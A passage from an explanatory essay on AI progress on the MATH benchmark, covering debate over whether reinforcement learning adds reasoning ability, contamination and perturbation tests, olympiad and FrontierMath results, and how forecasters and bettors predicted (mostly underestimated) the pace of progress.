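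The new stage was also cheap for DeepSeek. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning cost about $202,000 at rental prices, excluding pretraining. This small addition raised the AIME score by 62 points, which suggests that the pretrained model already had much of what it needed. *DeepSeek-R1* draws the same conclusion.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts is right. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

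One study compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on MATH-500 and five other mathematics tests. The trained versions solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models solved more on every test. On one test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Training had apparently made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but less likely to solve some that the base model solved only rarely.

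Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the AIME problems that the models solved least often. For the base model, five of the six clear cases included at least one sound solution. They also found that distillation from a stronger model did extend what the smaller model could solve. Most of their mathematics experiments used modest training runs on GSM8K and MATH problems, so the results may not hold for runs on the scale of o1 or R1. They suggest that more scaling might change the results.

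Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives*, argue that reinforcement learning does create new abilities. Because step accuracies multiply, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves a five-step problem in only 0.24% of attempts. If training on easier problems raises the step accuracy to 70%, the success rate rises to 17%, even though the model never practised five-step problems. They trained models on single operations in four artificial algebraic systems, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Success rates on these longer problems correlated with the product of the step accuracies, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

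Much of this disagreement is about what counts as an ability. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if it fails all 128 attempts. But a model that solves a problem 0.24% of the time has only about a one in four chance of solving it within 128 attempts, and would almost certainly solve it within 2,000. Yue and colleagues would count such a model as already having the ability.

A model that lacks even the steps needed to solve a problem is a harder case, because it never earns a reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, a planned progression of training problems, can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

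Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or draws out existing ones matters less for the 2021 claim than for deciding what deserves the credit. Hendrycks and colleagues were forecasting accuracy with one attempt, which rises when a model solves routinely what it used to solve rarely, even if it gains no new ability. If reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities the model already has, much of the credit belongs to pretraining, and so to model size and data. Some of that data may have contained model-written reasoning. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages it used included many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

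### What a score above 90% leaves open

Later models were probably trained on some MATH problems from the web, though developers try to filter them out. DeepSeek removed about six million texts from its mathematical pretraining data because they shared a ten-token sequence with a test question or solution. This kind of filter misses paraphrases, and DeepSeek concedes that benchmarks from before 2024 may be contaminated.

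New contests give a better check. Lightman and colleagues tested their system on 84 questions from AMC papers released after they had compiled the pretraining data. With 100 attempts per question, the step grader scored 53.2% and voting 32.8%. Both scores are well below those on MATH, perhaps partly because MATH also includes easier problems, but the grader's lead over voting was even larger than on MATH. DeepSeek used China's 2024 national olympiad, held after the July 2024 cutoff of its base model's data. R1 scored 78.8%, V3 43.2% and GPT-4o 10.8%, differences that memorised test problems can't explain.

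Errors in the answer key become important near the top of the scale. At 97.3%, R1 misses only 13 or 14 of the 500 problems. Five wrong reference answers, or five correct responses that the grading program failed to recognise, would account for more than a third of its apparent mistakes. Differences of a point or two between the best models on MATH-500 therefore mean very little.

Models may also learn to recognise types of problem and apply a stored method without understanding it. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) cites many studies that reach this conclusion. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having 12 doctoral students rewrite 279 level 5 problems in two ways. The original method still solves the simple version, but not the hard version, which looks almost the same as the original problem.

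| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath, a small specialised model, shows signs of memorisation. It solved 32% of the original problems that came from MATH's training set but only 5% of those from the test set, and simple changes to the problems cut its overall score by almost two thirds. The reasoning models do not show these signs. o1-mini did about equally well on problems from both sets, and simple changes did not lower its score. An earlier study by Srivastava and colleagues found that changing the numbers in MATH problems cut models' scores by 58% to 80% in relative terms. Huang and colleagues saw no such collapse and took this as a sign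 of progress.

o1-mini's score fell by about 16 points on the problems with hard changes. Part of that drop is due to the problems being harder, since the students were told to write versions that needed deeper mathematics. To find out how much came from misapplied methods, the team read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed 40% of them to memorisation. If that share held for all its errors on the hard set, misapplied methods would account for about 9 points, though 20 errors are too few for a precise estimate.

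One of their examples involves ten people at a round table, three of whom are chosen at random to give a presentation. The original problem asks for the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the first and third must each sit next to the second, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes answered 1/12, but it got the problem right in half of 20 trials, and the team attributed only 30% of its mistakes to memorisation. The model seems to have been prone to reusing the original method, but it could often avoid doing so.

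### Competition mathematics since 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) avoids several of these problems. Its questions are new each year, and contestants must write full proofs, so guessing the final answer correctly earns little credit. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had reached gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems. In July 2026 AI systems achieved perfect scores.

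FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, goes well beyond school competitions. Most of its problems are unpublished, which reduces the risk of contamination, but less so for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI funded the original benchmark and had access to most of its problems. The best score on the hardest part, Tier 4, was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

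## What forecasters expected and how they did

The MATH paper argued that the field would probably need new algorithms, but it didn't estimate how long they would take. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the paper, paid forecasters to predict the best score on the test at four later dates. A model could use any method, so the forecasts show how fast people expected the field to improve but provide little evidence about what model size alone could do.

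### The Hypermind contest

Steinhardt's research group ran the contest in 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. It covered four benchmarks: MATH; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level; Something Something v2, a video recognition test; and a version of the image test CIFAR-10 in which an attacker alters the pictures to fool the model. Between 60 and 70 participants predicted the best score achieved by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check their confidence as well as their best guesses. Each benchmark had a single $5,000 prize pool covering all four dates.

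Eligible models could show their work and train on anything except the test set. Developers did not have to release their models, but the score had to appear in a paper or an official announcement. Steinhardt would settle doubtful cases.

| 30 June | Forecast for MATH, made in 2021 | Best eligible score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| 2024 | 31% | at least 69.6% |
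| 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |

The last two outcomes are lower bounds, because a record can't fall. Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, ran a question with the same dates, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022). It had not settled the answer when forecasting closed in June 2025. The 94.8% comes from a separate Metaculus question about the best score before 2025, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). It equals the score OpenAI announced for o1, probably on the 500-problem subset.

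In 2022, Minerva almost reached the score forecast for 2025. Steinhardt considered what to conclude from the forecasting error in a talk that year, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising*.

He had thought that even these forecasts overestimated the speed of progress. In August 2021 he wrote that he was not sure the top of his own range would have included 50%. The forecasts implied about 80% by 2028, which he said "still just seems wild to me". So at least one of the paper's authors expected the necessary advances to take many years.

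Google published Minerva on 30 June 2022, the target date for the first forecast, which was 12.7%. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, that forecast would have been about six points too high instead of 38 points too low, though the 2023 forecast would still have been wrong.

The 2022 forecasts were closer on the other benchmarks than on MATH. MMLU reached 67.5% against a forecast of 57.1%, and the video test reached 75.3% against 73.0%. Accuracy on the altered images was 66.6%, short of the predicted 70.4%. The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Steinhardt found the shortfall on altered images somewhat worrying because it suggested that safety properties were improving more slowly than abilities. The shortfall also suggests that the forecasters were not too cautious on every benchmark.

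### Were the forecasters at fault?

Several things may help explain the miss. The prizes averaged only about $80 per person for each benchmark, or $20 per date. Hypermind's interface limited how wide some distributions could be, which could make forecasters look more certain than they were. The participants may also have lacked skill, or at least experience with questions about AI.

Eli Lifland's forecast is one test of these excuses. According to his *Personal forecasting retrospective*, he ranked first overall on INFER, a forecasting platform, and his team, Samotsvety, won the platform's first two seasons. Yet he called his MATH forecast "quite poor". He had not used the widest distribution the interface allowed. He would have put more weight on high scores if the interface had let him combine several curves, but he was 90% confident that Minerva's result would still have been above his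 95th percentile. This limit may have mattered more on MMLU, where he gave a 40% chance that it explained why the result fell outside his 90% interval.

Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast, using software that put no limits on the distributions. The team gave about a three in four chance that the best score in 2026 would be below 50.3%, the score Minerva reached in 2022. It is hard to attribute this underestimate to prizes, software or lack of skill. The forecast is not fully independent of Lifland's, since he belonged to the team.

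Steinhardt later accepted part of the criticism, writing that Hypermind's participants seemed weak on AI questions, or had not tried hard enough. But Samotsvety's forecast, which he had used as a check on theirs, was also too low.

A reader of Steinhardt's 2022 review suggested that past benchmarks would have been a better guide. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. By mid-2021, researchers had tried few systems on MATH, and they had tested GPT-3 without having it write out its steps. The reader therefore thought that forecasters should have spread their estimates widely and given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was hindsight. The advice still seems sound, and it also applies to the 10³⁵ estimate.

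The contest is weak evidence of what machine-learning researchers expected, because its participants were paid forecasters, not a sample of the field. Steinhardt guessed that the median researcher would have done worse, because the forecasts had surprised him even though he thought he expected faster progress than most researchers did. His guess is reasonable, but no one had recorded researchers' predictions in advance.

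The contest also provides less evidence than its four benchmarks and four dates might suggest, because the results were not independent. One early breakthrough on MATH was enough to make the forecasts for every later date wrong, and advances in language models raised scores on both MATH and MMLU. The contest shows that one group badly underestimated one burst of progress, but not whether forecasters usually do so.

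### Steinhardt's forecast for 2023

In July 2022, after Minerva, Steinhardt made his own forecast for the following June. He and his research group spent an hour collecting evidence and then estimated the score in several ways:

- The record had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021. Another year at that rate would bring it to 85%. Progress on other benchmarks often slowed after a big early jump, so he assumed 60% of the old pace, which gave 71%.
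- He listed ways to improve on Minerva and estimated what each might add. If a large laboratory tried, his median gain was 21 points, which also led to 71%.
- From how often laboratories published leading language models and mathematics papers, he put the chance of no significant progress at about 12%.

His combined median was 71%. He raised it to 73% because the Metaculus median was 74%, and gave 55% and 90% as his 10th and 90th percentiles. Hypermind's forecasters had a median of 64.1%.

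The result on MATH was 69.6%, from GPT-4 with majority voting. Steinhardt (2023) reported in *AI forecasting two years in* that this fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution. All three median forecasts were within six points of the result. Hypermind still did badly on MMLU, where its median forecast was 72.5% and the best score was 86.4%.

A forecast can be right for the wrong reasons, so Steinhardt compared the improvements he had expected with his later guesses about what raised the score.

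| Source of improvement | Points expected in 2022 | Points estimated in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better selection than majority voting | 8, perhaps up to 25 | about 10, but ineligible |
| Better chain of thought | 3 to 5, perhaps up to 10 | 8 |
| More fine-tuning on mathematics | about 5 | −1 |
| Better balance of model size and training data | 4, if anyone tried it | 4 |
| A larger model | about 2, if anyone built one | 5 |
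| More general training data | not considered | 2 |

The step grader, which scored 78.2%, did improve selection, but Steinhardt excluded that score because the grader's training data included problems from the MATH test set. The other estimates add up to 18 points, slightly less than the actual gain of 19.3 points.

Steinhardt's estimate of 8 points for chain of thought refers to a preparatory step. Lightman and colleagues had GPT-4 write solutions to MATH training problems, kept those with correct answers and trained the model on them. They wanted only to make the format consistent, but Steinhardt suspected that this training also improved the reasoning. A similar procedure had raised another model's GSM8K score from 74% to 82%.

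On these estimates, 11 of the 18 points came from a larger model, more general training data and a better balance between the two. Scaling in this broad sense therefore accounts for a larger share of the improvement than size alone did in the Minerva comparisons. But OpenAI had not said how large GPT-4 was or what data it used, so the breakdown is largely guesswork. Steinhardt had identified most of the sources of improvement, but he underestimated the gain from size and expected a gain from mathematical data that did not come. His median forecast was close partly because these errors offset each other.

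In July 2022, Metaculus's median forecasts for later dates were 83% for June 2024 and 88% for June 2025. The 2025 forecast was at least about 7 points too low, while Hypermind's original forecast had been at least 43 points too low. The final median on Barnett's question was about 95%, almost exactly matching the 94.8% result, but o1's score had been public for more than three months by then.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

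A larger forecasting exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022, overlapping with Minerva's release. It rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about threats to humanity. Its 169 participants included superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong forecasting record, and experts in the subjects of the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

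| AI question | Superforecasters' probability for the outcome | Experts' probability for the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These figures come from the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Even after Minerva, neither group thought the eventual MATH score was likely.

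In the first stage, superforecasters put only a 5% chance on a MATH score above 55% in 2024, though Minerva had already reached 50.3%. The experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80%. Steinhardt attributes the superforecasters' low estimate to their failure to predict Minerva, and suggests that the experts may have done better because they learned of it in time.

Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and hydrogen, but their forecasts were more accurate only for AI. Their better AI forecasts may partly reflect optimism rather than expertise, although the AI and climate experts were not necessarily the same people.

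Individual forecasters of either kind also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the existing trend. The median forecast was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat continuing the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

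Trend lines worked much less well for MATH. The trend before Minerva was nearly flat, and Hendrycks and colleagues extended it to predict that strong performance would require an impractically large model. The trend just after Minerva was so steep that continuing it gave 85% for June 2023, about 15 points too high. Extrapolation may be the best simple rule for most questions but a poor one for a benchmark when methods have just changed or are about to change.

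### Barnett's bet

In April 2022, two months before Minerva, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against very rapid progress towards artificial general intelligence (*A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*). They listed seven milestones and offered to bet that at most one would be reached by the start of 2026, at even odds, or by the start of 2030, at 3:1 in their favour. Two of the milestones were a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator and a gold medal at the IMO. The others covered MMLU, programming, very large training runs, dishwashing robots and self-driving cars.

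Two people took the bet. Tomás B. staked $500 against their $500 on the 2026 date, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 date.

After Minerva, Matthew Barnett put his chance of winning at about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. He conceded and paid in March 2023, when he had not yet lost but thought he probably would. Tamay Besiroglu conceded in December 2023. If a score on the 500-problem subset of MATH counts, they would have lost the 2026 bet on mathematics alone, because o1's MATH score in September 2024 and the IMO results of July 2025 meet two of the milestones.

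After Minerva, Barnett first concluded that MATH was easier than he had thought, rather than that language models were unexpectedly good at mathematics. He had relied on descriptions of the test as very hard, including its creators' own, and had not looked closely at the problems. When he did, he found many that needed only a standard method, and he later estimated that about 80% were of this kind. He also noticed that a fine-tuned GPT-2 had set the 6.9% record.

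One of the people betting against Barnett disagreed, arguing that if prompting and cleaner data could raise the score so much, the models of early 2022 must already have had much of the ability. Barnett had a point about the test being easy, but the later IMO results make it hard to argue that this was the main surprise. Later comparisons of models of the same size also show that early scores were a poor measure of what a model of that size could learn to do.

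### Forecasts since 2025

Forecasts show some signs of improvement. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people surveyed by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
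| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |

The median FrontierMath forecast was off by less than a percentage point, although the best score had been only 2% shortly before. OpenAI's o3 model raised that score to 24% while the survey was running. Participants who knew of o3 had evidence that reasoning models worked on such problems, much as Steinhardt had Minerva's results when he made his July 2022 forecast. The 2021 forecasters had no comparable result for MATH.

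The survey's participants also differed from Hypermind's. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience with AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their success therefore can't show that forecasters in general have improved. But they underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion.

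In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found most of them too low (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own March 2025 article projected existing trends to the end of 2026. Its figures were also too low, even though he had correctly expected the main drivers of progress, including reinforcement learning and extra compute at the time of answering, to keep working.

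Most forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress, but some who expected very rapid progress overestimated it. Before the Hypermind contest, an analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI had found weak, inconclusive evidence of a bias towards predicting faster progress than occurred, according to a 2023 review published by Open Philanthropy. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid AI development and found that progress on its numerical measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%.

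In his 2022 review, Steinhardt wondered whether AI systems could improve at forecasting as quickly as they had at mathematics. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that by November 2026 they equalled or beat the best human forecasters on conventional questions. It is less clear how well they do on other kinds of question, such as what would follow if a particular event happened.
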